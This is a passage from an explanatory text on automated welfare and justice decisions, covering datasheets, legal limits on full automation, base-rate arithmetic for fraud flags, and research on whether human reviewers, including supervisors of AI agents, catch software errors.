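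Their concern is reasonable, but an agency that never measures unequal treatment can't correct it. The deletion rule is a more practical difficulty. In Amsterdam, the bias seemed to disappear after reweighting, then returned in the opposite direction. A city that deleted its test data as soon as a correction appeared to work would have to collect the data again to detect such a reversal. It should therefore wait for results from live use before treating a bias as corrected. The ban on sharing also makes outside audits harder. Lighthouse Reports got around a similar obstacle by designing tests for Amsterdam to run itself and share only the totals, but this meant trusting the city's figures.

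### What a datasheet records

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam to rerun parts of its analysis, the city could not reproduce its original division between training and test data. A datasheet can help to prevent this. Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing it from the sheets that accompany electronic components. It is a document in which a dataset's makers answer questions about:

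- why they created it and who paid;
- what it contains, including known errors and missing information;
- how and when they collected it;
- how they cleaned and labelled it;
- what people should and should not use it for;
- how they distribute it and who will maintain it.

For the two districts, a useful datasheet entry would read, "Inspectors visited 300 people in the east and 100 in the west." A developer who saw it would know not to compare the raw totals. Unlike an archivist's log of provenance and appraisal, a datasheet travels with the data to people who never met the original team. "Datasheets for Datasets" advises against automating the answers, because writing them is meant to make the dataset's creators think about their choices. But a datasheet only describes the data. It can't reveal a fault its writers don't know about, and it becomes misleading if nobody updates it.

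### Who should sign off, and what reviewers cannot see

Each check needs a named person who understands the fault and can delay the system. Developers should not approve their own work alone, because they have a deadline to meet. A benefits agency could sensibly divide the checks as follows.

| Fault | Check | Who signs off | Can a reviewer see it in one case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Recheck a random sample of old findings | Head of the benefits service | Rarely |
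| Uneven recording | Inspect random samples to one standard | Statistician outside the project | No |
| Missing groups | Measure errors for each group | Statistician outside the project | No |
| Wrong matches | Compare a sample with the original records | Managers of both databases | Yes, with both records |
| Leakage | Record when staff fill in each column | Developer from another team | No |
| Change over time | Test on the newest cases, then every month | Manager who runs the system | Sometimes |
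| Feedback | Keep some investigations random | Head of investigations | No |

The data protection officer should advise on any use of sensitive data, and someone senior must take responsibility for the whole system. For high-risk systems, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, identify the groups at risk, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must also update the assessment when circumstances change. The official who signs the assessment should be able to switch the system off, as Groot Wassink did.

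Keller's caseworker can notice that the wages in Keller's file belong to another woman, but she can't tell from the file that inspectors visit Keller's district three times as often as the next one, or that the model misses most errors in a group the caseworker seldom meets. If the agency collects reviewers' corrections, it may spot a pattern, such as an unusual number of cleared flags from one district. To learn about missed cases, it also has to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged claims.

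## Deciding which cases software may settle alone

Rosa Keller's city can use random checks to find out how often its model is wrong. Its managers must still choose which decisions the model may make without a person, and they can ask four questions about each kind of decision.

1. Do fixed facts settle the outcome, or does somebody have to use judgement?
2. How much harm does a mistake do, and can the city undo it?
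3. If the software makes a prediction, how often is it right about the people it decides against?
4. Can those people understand the decision and challenge it easily?

Renewing a resident's parking permit does well on all four, whereas stopping Keller's rent money because of a score of 0.71 does badly. For the permit, the city's records show whether the driver still lives in the zone, she can correct a wrong refusal with a phone call, nobody has to predict anything, and the city can state in its letter which address disqualified her.

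### Fixed facts and judgement

Since January 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has allowed full automation only where it has a legal basis and officials have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An official has discretion if she may choose what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to let a family repay a debt in instalments. She has a margin of judgement if the law leaves her to assess a loosely worded condition, such as whether a candidate is suited to public office.

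Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters fully automate notices for the public broadcasting fee, as long as there is no discretion or margin of judgement. Households pay a flat rate, so there is usually little to judge.

German tax and social security law is more permissive. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that authorities in these fields may automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official, and that they choose whether to do so. But a claimant can give them a reason to involve an official only if the form has space to state it. According to *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, the reform that introduced section 35a also confirmed that authorities must still investigate the facts when they automate a procedure.

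The German test concerns what the law leaves open, but a case can be hard to decide even when the rule is fixed. For example, a rule may require an official to cut a claimant's benefit if she lives with a partner, but someone must still work out whether she and her flatmate are a couple. An agency should therefore check whether the facts are in dispute as well as whether the rule is fixed.

France also limits the kind of software an authority may use. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed more administrative decisions to rest on an algorithm alone, but it set conditions. The authority must be able to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the program handled their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings must stay secret, or on one that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

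This still permits some machine learning. The weights in Keller's model change only when developers retrain it, so the city could check and approve each new version. The duty to explain is harder to meet. A city can explain a savings limit in one sentence, but it may be unable to explain in detail why hundreds of weights produced 0.71.

### Harm, choice and time

Some mistakes matter too little to justify a reviewer's time. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give the example of a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them offers, where a wrong prediction wastes an advertisement. They would demand more justification where the consequences are severe, where the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity, and where people have nowhere else to go. A defendant, for example, can't choose another court the way a rejected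 job applicant can usually try another employer.

People can lose their homes over small mistakes that are corrected too late, so managers should also estimate how much harm a typical mistake will have done by the time someone discovers it. If they can't promise to correct it before serious harm occurs, a person should make the decision first, or it should be postponed.

### Why most flagged claimants may be honest

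Suppose the city now looks only for fraud, which is rarer than error. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. The system flags 80 per cent of these, or 160, and 5 per cent of the 9,800 honest claims, or 490. About three in four of the 650 flagged claims are therefore honest.

The system is right about 95 per cent of honest claimants, but because there are 49 of them for every fraudulent one, it flags about three honest claimants for each fraudulent one it catches. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds flagged and *f* the share of honest claims flagged, the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25 per cent. If a fifth of all claims were fraudulent, about 80 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct. A supplier that tested its product on suspicious files could therefore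 report a much higher figure than the city would get by using the product on everyone.

Moving the threshold changes the balance. The figures for the other two thresholds are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are honest | Frauds missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower | 190 | 1,470 | 89% | 10 |
| Original | 160 | 490 | 75% | 40 |
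| Higher | 100 | 98 | 49% | 100 |

At the higher threshold, the system misses half the frauds, and about half the people it flags are still honest. To catch 160 frauds with 95 per cent of its flags correct, it could flag at most eight of the 9,800 honest claimants.

Automatic approvals are wrong much less often than automatic refusals. Of the 9,350 claims that the system does not flag at the original threshold, only 40 are fraudulent, or fewer than one in 200. The rate is this low mostly because few claimants commit fraud, and approving every claim would be right 98 per cent of the time. Even so, the city can defend paying unflagged claims without a reviewer far more easily than it can defend refusing flagged claims without one.

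In medicine, for example, economists proposed predicting which older Americans would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, so that surgeons could operate on others instead. Wang and colleagues point out that, by the economists' own figures, replacing the riskiest tenth of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Nearly four in five of the patients who lost their place would lose it because of a wrong prediction.

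### How well can anyone predict a life?

Better software would reduce these mistakes, but by how much depends on what it is predicting. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Competing teams received data up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they submitted 160 models, all of which performed poorly.

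The usual measure, R², is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best model for predicting grades scored 0.19, even though the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child. A regression with four inputs chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best models.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because the model has not found the true pattern in the data, and more cases or a better method can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because people with identical data go on to have different outcomes, and only different data or a different task can reduce it.

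A boy called Charles in the study is an example of the second kind. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. No data recorded by the age of nine could have revealed that he would be attending an online school that term from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

Because the six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. Household income was much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.53, but a model with a single input usually performed almost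 as well as the more complex ones.

These predictions were made six years ahead, using models trained on only about 2,100 families. Welfare agencies often predict weeks or months ahead and have far more cases, so their models may do better. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested whether more cases help. Teams used official records on millions of residents to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and only 55 per cent of those it picked out had one. Beyond about 100,000 cases, extra data hardly helped.

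A model trained on about 1,000 survey respondents made better predictions for the same people, probably because the survey asked them whether they wanted children. An agency considering another million records might learn more by asking the claimant a question.

The Dutch study also counts against the view that lives are simply unpredictable. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy to estimate the best score any model could reach. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of births a model identified with the share of its predicted births that happened. The ceiling for the official records was between 0.88 and 0.96, while the best model reached 0.59. Other kinds of chance may explain part of the gap, but better data and methods might close some of it.

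### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and deciding what happens to that person on the strength of it. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight systems for close study, and tested seven objections against each:

- a good prediction may not show which action would help;
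- the label may not measure what the agency cares about;
- the training data may come from different people or conditions;
- the future may be too hard to predict;
- errors may fall more heavily on some groups;
- people may have no real way to contest the result;
- people may change their behaviour to suit the model.

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. Some of that evidence came from similar systems or from their own reasoning, so the results show recurring risks more than proven faults in all eight. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, whereas today campaigners usually have to prove that it does harm.

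Defenders of automation reply that leaving decisions to humans may be worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calculates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and finds large benefits in each case at no net cost to the government. It recommends far more development and careful evaluation before these programmes are expanded. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing American judges' bail decisions with a model could reduce detention before trial by 40 per cent without increasing crime.

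A weak prediction can be worth using if officials would predict even less well. COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, was about as accurate as people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Adding a reviewer won't make the future predictable, so it makes more sense to let less depend on the prediction.

Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. An agency with too few places can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It can also use broad categories that the public understands, as American states did when they offered COVID-19 vaccines first to health workers and older people. Or it can enlarge the programme so that fewer people compete. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) works out, for some simple statistical models, when better predictions improve welfare more than wider access would. In a related model in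 *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

Keller's case differs from all of these because it requires no prediction. An investigator can read her payslips instead. The city can use the score to choose whose payslips to read first, but the score is a poor substitute for reading them.

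### Can the person challenge it?

Keller can't tell from a bare score what to dispute, whereas a claimant refused for having too much in savings can produce a bank statement. According to Wang and colleagues, people need three things to be able to challenge a decision: an explanation, access to the data about them and a practical way to have mistakes corrected. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer enough of these. Providing them takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

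Before launch, an agency could show a draft refusal to 20 former claimants and ask each of them which fact they would have to disprove to overturn it. If most can't answer, software should not issue that refusal alone.

It is also easier to publish the criteria for a decision when they are fixed facts than when they feed a prediction. Publishing a savings limit does little damage, because a claimant can't easily change her bank balance without spending the money. A predictive system may become less accurate once people know its inputs. Job applicants, for example, already fill their CVs with words they expect screening software to score highly.

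### Four ways to divide the work

We can use the 10,000 claims to show the drawbacks of each way of dividing the work between software and people. For the design that sends uncertain cases to a person, we assume the software refuses everyone above the higher threshold, approves everyone below the original one and passes on those in between.

| Design | Files a person reads | Honest people refused by software alone | Frauds paid without review |
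|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software settles everything | 0 | 490 | 40 |
| Software approves; a person decides possible refusals | 650 | 0 | 40 |
| Software settles clear cases; a person decides uncertain ones | 452 | 98 | 40 |
| A person decides everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes, which may be numerous.

Full automation is defensible when the rules are fixed and the facts undisputed, but it is hard to defend here. If a person decides every case, it takes 9,350 reviews to find 40 more frauds, and staff will probably hurry through all 10,000 files. That approach suits small numbers of grave decisions, such as whether to take a child into care.

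For most benefits, the best starting point is to automate approvals and send possible refusals to a person. Compared with sending only uncertain cases, this requires 198 more reviews but prevents 98 honest people from being refused without human review. It also assigns staff to the cases where the software is least reliable.

The agency has to define "approval" carefully, because an award of €300 to someone who claimed €500 is partly a refusal. The agency may also reclaim a mistaken payment as a debt two years later, so claimants who reported their circumstances honestly need protection. Approval can also be the harmful outcome. A wrongly granted gun licence can lead to someone's death, and a loan that the borrower can't repay may leave her worse off than a rejection. In such cases the agency should work out which outcome does the serious harm and have a person decide before that outcome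 takes effect.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending a person only the cases where the model has low confidence works if those are the cases it gets wrong, but often they aren't. A model has high confidence when similar records nearly always had the same label, so if those records share a fault, it will give wrong answers with high confidence. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model which learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of being readmitted. Hospitals had tended to put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor could have let the software classify them as safe.

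The same could happen to Keller. If sudden jumps in income in the old files almost always went with an error, her late wages might give her a score of 0.98 instead of 0.71. The city would then refuse her automatically, while a claimant with a score of 0.65 got a caseworker.

A second model may not help, because models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In the Dutch competition, the five best models based on official records all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found a similar problem with language models. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 topics under eight set-ups. Where all eight gave the same answer, about one answer in five still differed from the human coders' label.

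The number of cases that reach a person can also depend on technical details. In every set-up, Yorke sent an answer for review if its confidence score was below 0.99, yet the share sent ranged from 0.9 to 41 per cent. This was partly because in some set-ups the program read the score before the model had reached its final answer. A manager who approved "review of uncertain cases" could therefore get 11 reviews or nearly 500 without knowing why.

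Considering harm as well as confidence is better than relying on confidence alone. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a theoretical rule for reading financial documents that weighs the expected loss from a machine error against the cost of review and the chance that the reviewer also gets it wrong. If a refusal has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and a wrong refusal does €5,000 of damage, the expected loss is €100. A review that costs €40 and catches half the mistakes reduces the total to €90, so it is worth doing even though the software's confidence is 98 per cent. With only €10 at stake, the same review would cost more than it could save, even if the software were no more accurate than chance.

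This calculation needs a reliable error rate for the cases where the software is confident, and the city can get one only by checking some of them. Even if staff check 300 of these decisions at random and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean 90 mistakes in 9,000 such decisions.

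## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Sending Rosa Keller's flag to a caseworker helps her only if the caseworker notices that the flag is false. Experiments and official records show that reviewers catch some wrong outputs but also overturn many correct ones. When the software is more accurate than its reviewers, their changes usually make the results worse. Reviewers have done better when they could use facts the software lacked.

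### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, for example by confirming Keller's flag even though a payslip in the file explains the jump in income. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example by paying an unflagged claim that contains an obvious forgery.

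Time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's advice too readily, worse. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice without good reason. They often lose faith in a program after seeing it err, even if they know it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that earlier researchers mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where somebody could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do.

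An agency can't tell from the override rate alone whether its reviewers catch errors. Suppose two caseworkers each review the city's 900 flags, of which 400 are correct and 500 are false. Each clears 300 flags.

| | False flags cleared | Correct flags cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caseworker who reads the files | 270 | 30 |
| Caseworker who picks claims at random | 167 | 133 |

Two reviewers can each override 33 per cent of outputs even if only one of them is checking anything. A useful test has to count the wrong outputs that reviewers correct separately from the right ones that they make wrong. This requires someone to establish the right answers independently, which is hard outside a laboratory.

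### Do people notice wrong outputs?

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania ran such a test by accident. Its staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, and they needed a supervisor's approval to turn away the cases that the software rated most dangerous. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong values into the model, often zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues used records of 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with what staff had done.

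Staff used their own judgement as well as the scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of cases where the score should have been higher, and in around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

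Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. When the software wrongly put a call in the most dangerous category, they still ordered an investigation 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all calls in that category. This result is closer to Keller's situation, because her score is also too high and an unnecessary investigation will harm her.

The fault in the study was in the model's inputs, and staff could look up the correct values in the county's own database, so the study doesn't show that they could spot a mistake in the model itself. Staff had also learned to judge calls before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the database access and the earlier experience both probably helped, and they leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

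Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct at three times the true rate.

Officials can also miss errors when no software is involved. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the court orders people to pay because they have not responded to the claim. Its staff lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each case and have to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company claiming the debt (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of these cases, for instance because the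 claim was too old, and should have awarded less in 10 per cent. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to stop the case, and the court rejected none of those six.

### Do overrides help or harm?

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people in the United States online and paid them to estimate how likely real defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants; 250 participants worked alone, and 304 also saw a prediction from software. The researchers knew what the defendants had actually done, so they could count how often each method wrongly rated someone as more likely than not to break the terms of release.

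| | False positive rate |
|---|---:|
| People alone | 17.7% |
| People who saw the software's prediction | 14.8% |
| Software alone | 10.1% |

The software improved participants' predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it. More confident participants made worse predictions, and participants' opinions of the software's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases.

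Judges might do better than people recruited online. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that an algorithm could substantially outperform a bail judge working alone, but this left open whether a judge who sees the algorithm's advice can improve on it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain one.

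A lenient judge will release more people who go on to miss court or get arrested, even if she chooses them well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 break the terms of their release. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her choices led to two more violations than the algorithm's would have.

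Nobody knows how the defendants a judge jailed would have behaved if she had released them. But the court assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at about the same time came before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Researchers can therefore use the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released.

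On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent of all the judges made overrides no better than random. The one in ten who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

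These results count against the claim that any human reviewer is a safeguard, but the review was cursory. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The judge typically asked the defendant nothing, and so had few chances to learn what the software missed.

Judges also respond to how the software presents its advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed what judges did even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against the software's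 advice may have to defend that choice if the person commits a crime, whereas a judge who followed the advice can point to it.

Public pressure can make human reviewers follow algorithmic recommendations more often without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and the rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

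### Does review reduce discrimination?

The software in Green and Chen's experiment did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race in the profile. When the software gave a higher risk than people had estimated without its help, participants who saw its score moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the software did in 30 per cent of their judgements about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants.

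Part of the reason is that participants counted the same facts twice. The software had already raised a defendant's score for earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. Participants saw the same record in the profile and raised their estimates again. Removing race from a model's inputs does not prevent this. Green also cites field studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

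Results were better in Allegheny County. After the county introduced its software, the share of calls that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. For the cases the model rated most dangerous, the investigation rate did not appear to depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was. The best bail judges beat the algorithm on fairness as well as accuracy.

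An agency therefore has to measure the effect of its own reviewers as well as test the software. Worledge and colleagues replaced defendants' names in court files with names that Americans associate with particular racial groups and genders, and their AI assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. That is reassuring about the assistant, but the test didn't include the people who would use it.

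### Do people and software together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary, to combine experiments that measured performance in different ways. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

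People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
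| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the software has confused two species, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the software. If this is right, human reviewers will reduce accuracy in more and more tasks as software improves, unless they have information that the software lacks.

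The same researchers have since reviewed studies of generative AI, which includes language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the agents included 420 papers. The pattern was almost the same. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments had tested AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small.

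Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI instead proposed a complete answer and a person accepted or changed it, as in most official review. The 2026 analysis linked AI explanations to larger gains for people, while the 2024 analysis found no such effect. Neither result proves that one arrangement causes better work, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

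The right comparison depends on the choice an agency faces. If the law already requires a caseworker to decide Keller's claim, the city needs to know whether caseworkers decide better with the score than without it, and on average they do. If the city is considering adding a caseworker to a system that would otherwise run alone, it has to test the system with and without the caseworker, because it can't know in advance which works better.

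### Checking language models and agents

The most relevant recent trial for public bodies is the second part of the study of default judgments. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Some used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passage in the court file.

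Students with the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate and took a quarter less time. The gain was largest where they had to search through many pages for one fact. When a company asked for more money than it had originally claimed, students with the assistant caught the problem in 17 of 18 reviews, and those without it in 11 of 18. Checking whether the documents proved that the company owned the debt took more reasoning, and both groups missed half of the six cases where the proof was inadequate.

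On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone, but only by one to three percentage points, which could be chance. They caught most of its mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that students without the assistant had answered correctly. Highlighting sentences probably helped, because checking a highlighted sentence is much quicker than finding it.

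An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, is harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, employees of a technology company supervised the agent while it worked out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent showed its steps, but participants found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result.

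The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Each study had only 12 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the mistake is easy to make. A referee in Nevada could accept a wrong draft ruling for the same reason if it is well organised.

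People who supervise agents every day also look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers had trouble reviewing agents' code, and some treated passing automatic tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews can't show how many errors this let through, but a caseworker with too much to read might similarly check only that the draft cites the right law.

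### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Experimenters can assign people to groups at random, and they know the right answers. They can also show participants wrong scores on purpose, which Allegheny County could never have done with its staff. But most participants in these experiments are not officials. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that people recruited online do not represent experts and only make predictions, while experts have to make decisions. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court must still decide whether that justifies jail.

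Green and Chen's participants also had almost no chance to show what a person can add. The profiles contained the five facts that the software used, plus the defendant's race and gender. Participants couldn't phone an employer or ask why a defendant had missed an earlier hearing, so this kind of experiment can't test whether a caseworker would find out about Keller's overdue wages.

Other features of the laboratory probably make reviewers look better than they would be at work. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished within 12 minutes, whereas a caseworker reviews claims all day for years. Someone who knows she is being tested is likely to expect mistakes, but a caseworker may stop looking for them after 200 correct outputs in a row. Participants also don't have a manager who counts closed cases, and they don't risk being named in a newspaper for releasing the wrong person. But officials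 may also learn from experience, so it is hard to say whether a laboratory result is too optimistic or too pessimistic about a particular office.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. His first objection is that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though most of the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. Even the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight rely on measures with a poor record. Reviewers who can override software often do so wrongly, explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

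Green's second objection is that such policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer every criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. He rejects the reasoning in *Loomis*, where the court accepted the risk score partly because it had not changed the sentence. He argues that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, and needs a better safeguard than a judge's discretion if it does.

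The reviewer may also take the blame for the system's errors, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible than the detectives because the chief and the companies had chosen to use such a system.

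The best reply to Green is that many of these failures show how badly agencies organise review, and that reviewers can do much better under other conditions. Some evidence for this comes from Los Angeles, where court staff with about four minutes per case stopped none of the six cases that should have failed. Law students with a checklist, up to 10 minutes and no AI rejected such cases in 8 of 11 reviews. Their extra caution also led them to wrongly reject 18 per cent of the cases without a disqualifying defect, and they had just been trained and knew that researchers were watching. Still, a general human inability to find errors cannot explain so large a difference. In Allegheny County, staff who could look at the original records corrected many of the scores that were too low.

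Green accepts that better-designed review could help and considers it an open question how much. He doubts it could help enough, because agencies usually buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to check its predictions. This objection is persuasive for forecasts, such as those used in bail decisions, but weaker for claims like Keller's, which a caseworker can check against payslips.

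As he also points out, even excellent reviewers can't repair an unjust rule, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing one. They can only correct inaccurate outputs, and their accuracy would make the system easier to defend.

The reply can also become an excuse, because whenever review fails, an agency can promise to organise it better next time. Green's proposal would prevent this. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons for using it and evidence that the planned human review works, and obtain public approval. Supporters of well-organised review have no reason to object to providing that evidence.

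Keller's city could test in a few weeks whether its caseworkers catch the model's errors. Experienced staff would first establish the right answer for a few hundred old flagged claims. Other caseworkers would then review the same files at their normal pace, with the model's scores visible. If the files include 100 false flags and the caseworkers clear 60 of them, the true rate at which they clear false flags is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The city would also have to count how many correct flags they cleared. If they clear false and correct flags at the same rate, the city should not tell claimants that human review protects them.

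## Organising review, explanation and appeal

Caseworkers who find the model's mistakes in a test may still miss them in an ordinary week, when each has 40 files a day to finish and a manager who questions every flag they clear. Whether they catch the mistakes and correct them depends on what they read, in what order, how long they have and how much power they have to change the outcome. Claimants also need a real chance to object, because many honest people will still be penalised even when the reviewers are good.

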